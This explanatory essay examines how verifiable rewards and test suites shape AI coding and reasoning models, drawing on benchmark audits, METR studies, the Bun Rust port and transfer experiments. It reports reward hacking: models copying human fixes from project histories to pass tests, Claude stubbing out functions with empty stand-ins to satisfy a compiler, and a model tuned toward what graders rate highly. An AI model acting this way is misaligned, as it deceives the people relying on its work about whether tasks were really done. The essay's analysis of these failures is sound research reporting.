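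If two of eight attempts pass, each passing attempt gets the advantage of +1.73 from the earlier worked example. One might be the two-line fix and the other fifty lines of tangled code that duplicate something Django already has. Both earn the same reward, so training makes both more likely.

Developers are supposed to keep benchmark problems like this one out of training, but training sets contain other problems in the same format. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) released 4,723 such problems for reinforcement learning, alongside a benchmark of 1,632 in seven programming languages.

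### From 2% to 80%

The best model that *SWE-bench* (2023) tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. Many of the problems turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 and in August 2024 published a set of 500, SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on this set was 80.9%. Removing unfair problems explains some of the rise, but surely not most of it.

Progress had slowed by then, with the top score gaining only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. The rate for the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI examined only problems that o3 did not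 solve consistently. Still, these roughly 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the set. A model that solved all the problems except these would score about 84%, so the best models were already near the limit.

Some models solved faulty problems anyway, apparently because they had memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required an "edit_only" option that the issue did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included a mention that Django might have added such an option around version 4.1. OpenAI also tested Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, and all of them could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes. GPT-5.2 reproduced the two new lines of the log-in fix word for word but misplaced them before the second username lookup.

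OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The newer benchmark's public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The top score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found faults in 200 tasks, and human engineers found faults in 249. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's count is higher partly because it also includes tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

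### Errors in both directions

A test suite can reject good code. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, a user of a tool that draws diagrams of programs wanted the diagrams to show each variable's type. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name which isn't in the problem description. If a solution uses any other name, the tests crash before they check anything. In another problem, the description covers one bug in a mathematics library, but the tests also check the fixes for two others.

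If a developer used the diagram problem for training, all eight attempts might solve it but use names other than "get_annotation". Every reward would then be zero, and the model would learn nothing. If one attempt happened to choose that name, it would receive an advantage of +2.65 and the seven other, equally good solutions would each receive −0.38, so the model would learn to guess or remember the name.

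A test suite can also accept bad code. If its tests cover only part of the requested feature, an incomplete patch earns the full reward. This was the fault chosen most often by the engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro for OpenAI on 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Because overly strict tests lower a model's score and lenient ones raise it, a benchmark with both could rate models too low or too high. OpenAI audited benchmarks, but training sets built from the same kind of material probably have similar faults, and few developers could pay six engineers to read each of several thousand tasks.

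### Would maintainers accept the code?

METR hypothesized in 2025 that training with verifiable rewards makes AI better at the parts of a job that a program can check. Its researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken people an average of 1.3 hours each. The model's patches passed all the human-written tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. The researchers then reviewed 15 patches by hand, including four that had passed, and found that none was ready to merge.

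| Problem | Share of the 11 patches that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, the passing patches had nearly as many problems as the failing ones. With only four passing patches, each counts for 25 percentage points, so the exact shares mean little. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to finish a passing patch, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. Such a patch could therefore still save time if reading and checking it took less than the remaining 50 minutes or so.

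A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, followed in March 2026. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had previously merged, and were not told which patches came from people.

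The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model with acceptable patches for 34% of the issues would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 points lower when maintainers judged their patches than they did on the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

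Wei's first condition for a checkable task is that everyone agrees what a good solution is, but these maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches, since on average they judged the patches to be 90% of the way to being mergeable.

Some of the rejected AI patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, even though they had passed the tests. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality.

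This fits the competence claim, but the study can't show that training on tests caused the gap. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, while a human programmer usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet also improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. Test scores still rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers, but this difference was only weakly significant, and it shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that had been the best at their release. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may be smaller for the much stronger models of late 2026.

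METR also checked whether the tests rejected good patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This can be consistent with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI's engineers checked whether the tests would reject some correct solution, while METR checked whether they had rejected a patch that a maintainer would merge. A patch that fails an unfair test may still be one that a maintainer would reject. METR's sample was also small and came from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects.

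### Copying the answer

Models can also pass tests without solving the problem, which is a form of reward hacking. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied the human solution from a project's record of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In METR's 2025 study, the model found the human fix on GitHub in several runs. Tests can't catch this copying because the copied solution is correct. If this happened during training, the model would learn to look for existing answers, which would not help it fix a bug that nobody has fixed before.

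METR kept the tests hidden, which made it very hard for the model to write code that works only on the tested inputs. Hiding the tests doesn't stop the model from copying the human fix, so the researchers also read the runs and excluded those in which the model had found it. OpenAI wants experienced programmers to write new benchmark tasks instead of taking them from public projects. These measures protect evaluations and would also help in training, although nobody can read millions of training runs the way METR read its few dozen.

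### Porting Bun to another language

A very thorough test suite lets AI do far larger jobs than fixing a single issue. Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, another programming language. The translation took 11 days. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

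Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without being translated. On one operating system there were about 60,000 tests, which made almost 1.4 million individual checks. The independent developer Simon Willison called this a crucial enabling factor. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, was a second verifier because it rejects code with certain kinds of mistakes. Its first full list had about 16,000 errors, which Sumner divided among as many as 64 copies of Claude. For each batch, one copy fixed the errors, two looked for faults in the fixes, and another corrected them. Once the program ran, Claude worked through the failing tests in the same way. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and eventually every test passed on all six platforms.

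When Sumner asked Claude to get the code to compile, it also took a shortcut, replacing functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. The compiler accepts such code, but the program no longer does its job. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the shortcuts stopped within hours. Before merging the new version, he also checked that the tests were running and that none had been skipped. This is the same problem as reward hacking, although none of it happened in training.

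The finished translation still had mistakes that the tests had missed. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, or things that had stopped working, all since fixed. One came from a command that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig always runs the code inside it, but Rust leaves that code out of the version users receive, so a needed step ran during development but was missing from the release. In another case, Claude left in a temporary number that cut the maximum number of long file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded the new limit.

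Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, doubts that passing the tests justified merging the code. Sumner had wanted to leave Zig because Bun kept having crashes and memory leaks. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Kelley asks why tests that failed to catch those bugs should be trusted to check a million lines of code that no person had reviewed. Sumner did read a lot of the code, though nobody could read all of it closely in 11 days. His better answer is that Rust's compiler prevents many of the memory errors that the tests had missed. This protection is weaker in the roughly 4% of the code marked "unsafe", where the compiler relies on the programmer to follow some of the rules.

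Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs and is 2% to 5% faster. Kelley replies that Zig also supports the technique behind the extra speed, and that some of the other improvements came from ordinary engineering that the team could have done without switching languages. Both men have a stake, since Sumner works for the company that sells Claude and Kelley leads development of the language that Bun abandoned.

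Prisma, which runs its customers' software on Bun, is a more independent source. It found that the Rust version behaved better under its conditions than the stable release it had been testing, and the new code was easier to contribute to. But it thought people still needed to audit the unsafe code and rework other parts in pieces small enough to understand. Bun (2026) released the Rust version to all users on 20 August.

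The port avoided one of the hardest parts of software development, deciding what a program should do. The old version already defined that, and any difference from it counted as a mistake unless it fixed a bug. A team building a new product has no old version to compare with. It can write tests for the features it has chosen, but it finds out whether people want those features only after people start using the product.

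## A training experiment: do gains on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones?

Few everyday requests have an answer that can be checked automatically. No test suite can check, for example, whether a chatbot has given a teacher good advice about a science project. This matters much less if training on mathematics also improves such advice, through transfer. Researchers can't determine whether it does by studying finished chatbots, because developers often combine RLVR with RLHF. Researchers can get closer to an answer by training copies of one small model in different ways and giving every copy the same tests.

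### The experiment as a grid

RLVR and RLHF differ both in the prompts that a model practises on and in the reward that its answers receive. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the two. Their main starting point was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters that had not yet been through instruction training. Each run used 5,000 prompts, went through them 15 times, and updated the model with the same algorithm, PPO. The prompts came from three collections:

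- Math: competition problems, such as the chance that the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7 form an odd number when arranged at random.
- Web: questions with known answers from many subjects, mostly science and engineering. One asks how much work friction does when someone drags a 150 kg mass for 10 metres.
- Chat: requests without an answer key, such as the teacher's, or a traveller's question about affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

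The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model that had no access to the answer key. The grid below gives each run's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of 805 open-ended instructions. An AI grader compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the percentage of comparisons that the run's responses win, adjusted for length.

| | Verifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Math prompts | 29.9 | 34.3 |
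| Web prompts | 35.1 | 47.8 |
| Chat prompts | No answers to check | 61.2 |

Opposite corners of the grid correspond to ordinary RLVR on mathematics (Math-RLVR) and ordinary RLHF on conversation (Chat-RM). The two resulting models were far apart on AlpacaEval 2 but close on tests with definite answers:

| | Before training | Math-RLVR | Chat-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
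| AIME, 2024–2026 | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

### From mathematics to conversation

Training on mathematics improved conversation, raising the AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3 to 29.9, but the improvement soon levelled off. The score was 27.2 after five passes through the prompts, 29.7 after ten and 29.9 after fifteen. Chat-RM reached 42.4 after five passes and was still improving at the end.

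A broader set of checkable questions might raise the plateau. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a set from about 5 million questions and instructions on the web. They kept questions with a short, human-written answer, then had a model attempt each one eight times and discarded those it always or never got right. About 230,000 questions remained, in subjects including physics, chemistry, finance and history. They trained a small language model to compare answers, because exact matching would reject "4.9 N·m" when the answer key has the equivalent "4.9 J".

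This worked well for questions of the same general kind. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, Ma and colleagues raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, from 51.6% to 62.8%. But when Yin and colleagues tested the model on AlpacaEval 2, it scored 30.3, almost the same as Math-RLVR, which used 5,000 problems. In Yin and colleagues' own runs, the more varied Web prompts helped a little, giving a score of 35.1. When they kept those prompts but replaced the verifier with a reward model, the score rose to 47.8.

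The reward model helped less on the Math prompts, adding only 4.4 points. One correct answer to a competition problem can't be much more helpful than another. To improve at conversation, models seem to need both a reward for good conversation and conversational prompts to practise on.

### From conversation to mathematics

The transfer from chat to mathematics is harder to explain. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were mathematical, and the training used no answer key, but Chat-RM finished within three problems of Math-RLVR on MATH500's 500 problems. Its reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of the problems to 20.0%, compared with 19.6% for Math-RLVR. Formatting errors were rare from the start, so better formatting alone cannot explain the gain.

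Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness from the preferences it was trained on. People usually prefer a right answer to a wrong one, so detecting mistakes helps a model predict their choices. If so, the training did include a check on answers, but an indirect one that came from the people who had compared them.

These results count against the strong claim that only checkable tasks can drive progress, because a reward model working almost entirely on other subjects produced most of the gain in mathematics. The results do fit a weaker form of the competence claim, in which training helps most with whatever it rewards. Math-RLVR fell behind in conversation because its training didn't reward it, and conversation improved a great deal when training did. When Yin and colleagues trained the finished Chat-RM further on mathematics with a verifier,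 its AlpacaEval 2 score dropped from 61.2 to 52.2.

The runs were also very short, at about 61,000 attempts each, roughly 1% as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero made. Training may therefore have ended before Chat-RM began to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The verifier-trained model's small lead on AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests, could also grow in a longer run, and the experiment gives no evidence that chat training alone could produce the proofs of 2026.

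It is also uncertain whether either method gave the model new abilities. With 32 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 33.3% of the 90 AIME problems, Chat-RM 36.7% and Math-RLVR 38.9%. On the 2026 exam alone, the untrained model solved the most problems, with 11 to Math-RLVR's nine and Chat-RM's eight. These numbers are small, but they resemble the results of Yue and colleagues, whose untrained models also caught up with the trained ones when given many attempts.

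### How much of the gain was learning to answer at all

A score of 4.3 is a very low starting point. On Arena-Hard, another open-ended test, a quarter of the untrained model's responses hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after Math-RLVR. Some of the rise in conversation scores may come from learning to answer the question and stop, which almost any sensible training would teach.

A run with a different starting model supports this suspicion. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta, could already follow instructions, and the transfer from mathematics to conversation nearly disappeared. Training it on mathematics with the verifier raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training with the reward model raised it to 35.1. The gains in mathematics were small too, with MATH500 rising from 43.6 to 46.8 in the verifier run, so there was less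 improvement to carry over.

The pattern held when the starting model was a larger, 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Math-RLVR scored 35.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 82.4 on MATH500, while Chat-RM scored 63.6 and 81.0. But 8 billion parameters is still small, and much larger models might transfer skills better.

The scores depend heavily on the grader. When Yin and colleagues replaced their usual grader, an older Qwen model, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Chat-RM's score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 and Math-RLVR's from 29.9 to 8.9. The order stayed the same, so Chat-RM's lead isn't specific to one grader. The lead also persisted on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting, so longer answers don't explain it.

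A more serious limit is that AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure which answer a grader prefers on reading it. A friendly, well-organized answer about Hong Kong could do well even if it recommended a hotel that closed last year, because nobody tries to book the room. The reward model and the graders both learned from judgments of how good a response looks, so Chat-RM was trained for something close to what the tests measure. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about sound judgment, which may require an answer that is unwelcome or that proves right only years later.

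### Transfer to other subjects

Other studies appear to disagree about transfer. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 released models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved elsewhere. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried over more of their gains than models trained by imitating worked solutions.

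To isolate the cause, they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics both ways. The imitation version below learned from reasoning written by a larger model.

| | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
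| Questions within a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Reinforcement learning preserved skills outside mathematics that imitation damaged. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities less than imitation did. On mathematics problems, it mostly made logical connectives such as "but" and "so" more likely, while imitation changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task.

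There is less evidence that this training improves skills outside reasoning than that it preserves them. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For four tests that need little reasoning, the result is 29%. But one of the four, CoQA, rose from 10.0 to 28.2 (a relative gain of 182%) and accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the total relative gain. Without it, the result drops to about 5%. As with the untrained Qwen model on AlpacaEval 2, the low starting score suggests that the model had trouble giving answers in the expected form.

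*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It compared 14 models before and after reinforcement learning on 16 benchmarks. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.6 percentage points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 1.5 points in others. Training on mathematics improved results in code, and vice versa, but training on either did not improve results in law, finance or medicine, which the paper calls "unstructured" because they require interpretation and broad knowledge. Training on these unstructured subjects did improve results in mathematics and code. The experiment with chat prompts showed the same one-sided pattern.

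Individual models varied widely around these averages. One gained 46 points outside its training subjects and another lost 28. Hu and colleagues therefore trained three copies of a single small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on general reasoning. None improved significantly outside its own subject, and the copies trained on mathematics and code got significantly worse there.

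Differences between the starting models may explain much of the disagreement. Huan and colleagues began with a model that had only been pretrained, so learning to reason step by step and finish with an answer could help it on almost any task. Hu and colleagues used a model that had only 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. If training on mathematics helps with other tasks mainly by teaching these general habits, then once a model has them, adding more mathematics should help less and less with those tasks.

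Both studies score answers against a key, even in law and medicine. Answering a multiple-choice question about a diagnosis is very different from deciding with a frightened patient whether to operate. The studies can show that training on mathematics fails to improve medical reasoning, but even a strong improvement would not have shown whether the model's advice to patients had improved.

### Losing a character's voice

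Training on checkable tasks can also weaken abilities that the verifier doesn't check. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied personas, which are instructions such as "you are a carpenter" that ask a model to speak in character. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RLVR on school word problems raised its average accuracy on such problems from 83.5% to 86.1% but lowered its score for staying in character from 3.19 to 3.06.

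Their explanation is that some styles of answering lead to the right answer more often. In a simplified model of the training, the share of each style changes as follows:

new share ∝ old share × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) · μ]

μ is the chance that an answer in that style is correct, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose a model uses a textbook style and a small child's voice equally often, and the textbook style is right 80% of the time and the child's voice 20%. If e^(1/β) is 11, the weights are 1 + 10 × 0.8 = 9 and 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3. Training then raises the textbook style's share from 50% to 75%, even though the verifier doesn't check style.

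Oh and colleagues found a simple remedy. They kept the verifier and added a randomly chosen persona to each training prompt, so the model practised answering correctly as many different characters. Accuracy stayed at 86.4%, and the score for staying in character rose to 3.41, higher than before training. The original loss was small and could partly be noise, but the result suggests that some side effects of RLVR come from narrow prompts and disappear when developers vary them, even without a reward for role-play quality.

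### Training a judge that reasons

When varied prompts aren't enough, developers have to find another source of reward. The easiest step is to keep an answer key and use a more flexible grader. Su, Yu and colleagues did this in *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains* (2025), using university exam questions in subjects including medicine, law, economics and psychology. Simple rules could reliably check only about 45% of the answers, but two different language models, given an expert's answer, nearly always agreed on whether a response was right. This lets developers use RLVR in many more subjects, but only for questions that examiners can write an answer key for.

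Training with a grader that makes occasional mistakes can leave a model worse than before. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues tested this on problems with answers, such as equations and matrices, that can be written in many equivalent ways. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 13.3% across their tests before training. It averaged 16.3% after training with a rule-based checker and 31.8% with a 120-billion-parameter model as the grader. With the small grader from *General-Reasoner*, it fell to 9.5%, even though that grader had agreed with human judgments in 83% of a set of difficult cases.

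Long-form answers have no single correct wording, so a grader can't look for an exact match. Training can instead reward reasoning that makes a good reference answer more probable. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that this method works for mathematics with short answers. On general instructions and written proofs, the method only matched ordinary imitation, and it did so by training the model to drop its reasoning altogether.

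RLLM, a method that Aggarwal and colleagues developed mainly at Meta, uses a language model that thinks before it gives a score. An ordinary reward model produces its score in one step, without writing out any reasoning. RLLM's training has two stages:

1. The model to be improved, with 1.7 billion parameters, answers each problem 16 times. A much stronger model marks the answers. A 32-billion-parameter model then learns to judge them by RLVR: it reasons about an answer, gives a score, and earns a reward of 1 if the score matches the stronger model's mark.
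2. The finished judge scores new attempts by the small model, and these scores serve as the reward. Only the score counts, and the judge's reasoning plays no further part.

The judge can also compare answers with each other, which suits requests without a right answer. Comparing every pair among eight answers, in both orders to cancel any preference for whichever comes first, takes 56 judgments. Comparing one randomly chosen answer with the other seven, also in both orders, takes 14. Aggarwal and colleagues regard rubrics as a special case of this approach, with the criteria written down instead of left to the judge.

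They report that RLLM beat both RLVR and RLHF on competition mathematics and physics and on open-ended instructions, with the largest gains when the training problems were hard to verify. RLLM had an advantage in the comparison with RLHF because its judge has four times as many parameters as the RLHF reward model, which was also used to train Chat-RM. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 graded the open-ended answers, so the gain there is again in how favourably a grader judges the answers.

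Developers already use similar methods in full-scale training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model of that name, describes using verifiers for checkable tasks and a reasoning reward model for the rest. The reward model estimates how likely a response is to beat a fixed reference answer. Responses with fabricated citations or overconfident claims receive zero, so these two common faults of persuasive writing are treated more like errors on a checkable task.

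Open-ended tasks still have no answer key. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that when correctness can't be verified, every reward is a proxy, which makes reward hacking more likely. In RLLM the proxy has several layers. The judge learns to reproduce a stronger model's marks, so its standard for a good answer includes any blind spots in those marks.

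RLLM also works well only if the judge is considerably more capable than the model it trains. Such a judge is easy to find for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but a company training the most capable model in existence has no stronger model to use. The company then depends on answers being easier to judge than to produce. Checking a mathematical proof is usually easier than writing one, but for advice whose consequences take years to appear, the judge may have no more information than the model it is grading.

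## AI research: METR's tests of tasks that need judgment

Programs can grade only some of the work in AI research. A researcher who rewrites a training script can time it before and after, but deciding whether a line of research deserves another six months takes judgment, and colleagues may still disagree about it when the six months are over. The field is a useful test of the neglect claim because lack of demand can't explain weak results. AI companies decide what to train, and they would gain more than almost anyone from a model with good research judgment.

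### Time horizons

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. "Length" means the time a skilled person needs. METR compares people's times with models' results on the same tasks, then fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *k* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and *k* is 1, the model has a 50% chance on a 4-hour task, 20% on a 16-hour task and 80% on a 1-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

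In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) used 228 tasks and estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Its older set of 170 tasks had given 109 days, so the trend depends somewhat on which tasks METR picks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. The strongest models solved most of the suite, so few tasks were left to show their limits. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours.

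The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 but leave the growth rate the same. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

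METR's time-horizon tests do not measure judgment. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that a program could score every task in its original study, which reduces "the need for sensible value judgments". Few of the tasks had penalties for mistakes, and none involved working with or against other agents. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) adds that most months-long human work requires collaboration, while all its tasks are self-contained. Even a three-year time horizon would therefore not establish that a model could take over a three-year project.

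### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

METR tried to fill this gap in November 2026 with new tests of publicly available models, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added some tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and others that were more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

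In one of the judgment tests, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. A program can confirm that an evaluation runs and produces a number, but someone has to judge whether researchers would learn anything they need to know from that number, and whether a model could get a high score without having the ability being tested.

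Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is consistent with the less favorable verdict if work can clear the bar without being useful. On that reading, the models had improved a great deal in a year but had not yet produced anything METR wanted to use. The graders were specialists judging work in their own field, so their standard was probably high and may have partly reflected taste.

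In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model needs this skill to grade work that has no answer key. But a test like this usually has to use some people's scores as the standard, so a model can lose points for disagreeing with those people as well as for being wrong.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Experts must read the work behind each result, so there will be fewer results, and a verdict such as "borderline" is hard to plot on a graph.

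### What happens on real research tasks

OpenAI has measured how its coding agents do on its own researchers' tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates these success rates for agents working on their own:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks of two to four hours. At this modest success rate, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months.

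The results by type of work fit the competence claim less well. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them and 25% that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. This last type of work is programming, which developers have trained models on as heavily as anything. Monitoring a run may be easier than changing a large and complicated system, even when the change is easy to test. OpenAI calls the uplift "jagged", and whether a program can grade the work explains only some of this unevenness.

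Researchers at OpenAI clearly find the agents valuable despite the failures. The median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at public prices. The median researcher also said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer to a separate question about giving up staff was 40% of the team.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, draws a much more sceptical conclusion from the same data. He calculates an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Forecasters often estimate new models' horizons from their scores on other benchmarks, and those estimates are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam attributes the gap to selection bias, because benchmarks need tasks that a machine can mark as passed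 or failed, and such tasks are more clear-cut than real work, even in computer science.

Some of that gap comes from differences in expertise among the people being timed. METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, while OpenAI's researchers are experts in their own systems. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If experts were ten times as fast, the remaining gaps would be factors of 3.3 and 4.1, or seven to eight months of progress at one doubling every four months. Naam's stronger point is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict.

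However, the 80% threshold can understate a model's ability on messy work. In October, the success rate fell only from 46% on OpenAI's shorter tasks to 35% on tasks twice as long, which suggests that many failures had little to do with length. If one request in four were impossible because of unclear instructions or a broken tool, no model could reach 80% at any length, and every model's 80% horizon would be zero. METR likewise warns that faults in 2% of its own tasks could put every model's 99% horizon at zero. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and tool errors, and he finds that the uncertainty doesn't change any of his overall conclusions much.

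Unclear instructions can also test a useful skill. A good colleague notices that a request is ambiguous and asks, or guesses correctly from what the person is working on. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, brilliant on extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. He says it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one commentator's impression, though he reports that most of the feedback was negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also conceded that the company had more work to do to make the new models nice to work with.

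### Progress when people supply the judgment

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and their report of 5 November 2026 concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This suggests that weak judgment is not holding AI research back, because if it were, the companies that rely most on AI should have gained little from it.

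According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR plotted the test scores of Anthropic's models over time, including three unreleased ones, and found that scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at roughly the same time. METR ruled out additional computing power as the cause. It thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of these could explain why it lasted.

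METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9 times what it had been, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR also looked for coming shortages of computing power, training data and ideas for better algorithms, and found none likely to slow progress within a year.

Good judgment from the models is not needed for a result like this. Suppose that decisions take a share *j* of the time in a research project, that people keep making them at the same speed, and that AI makes everything else *a* times as fast:

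overall speed-up = 1 / (j + (1 − j) / a)

If decisions take 20% of research time and AI triples the speed of the rest, research goes 2.1 times as fast. If AI did the rest instantly, research would go 5 times as fast. If decisions take half the time, the speed-up can never exceed 2 times. A company could double its pace with models that have no research judgment before reaching the limit. METR did not find that a bottleneck would arise within the next year, but one of this kind could still arise later.

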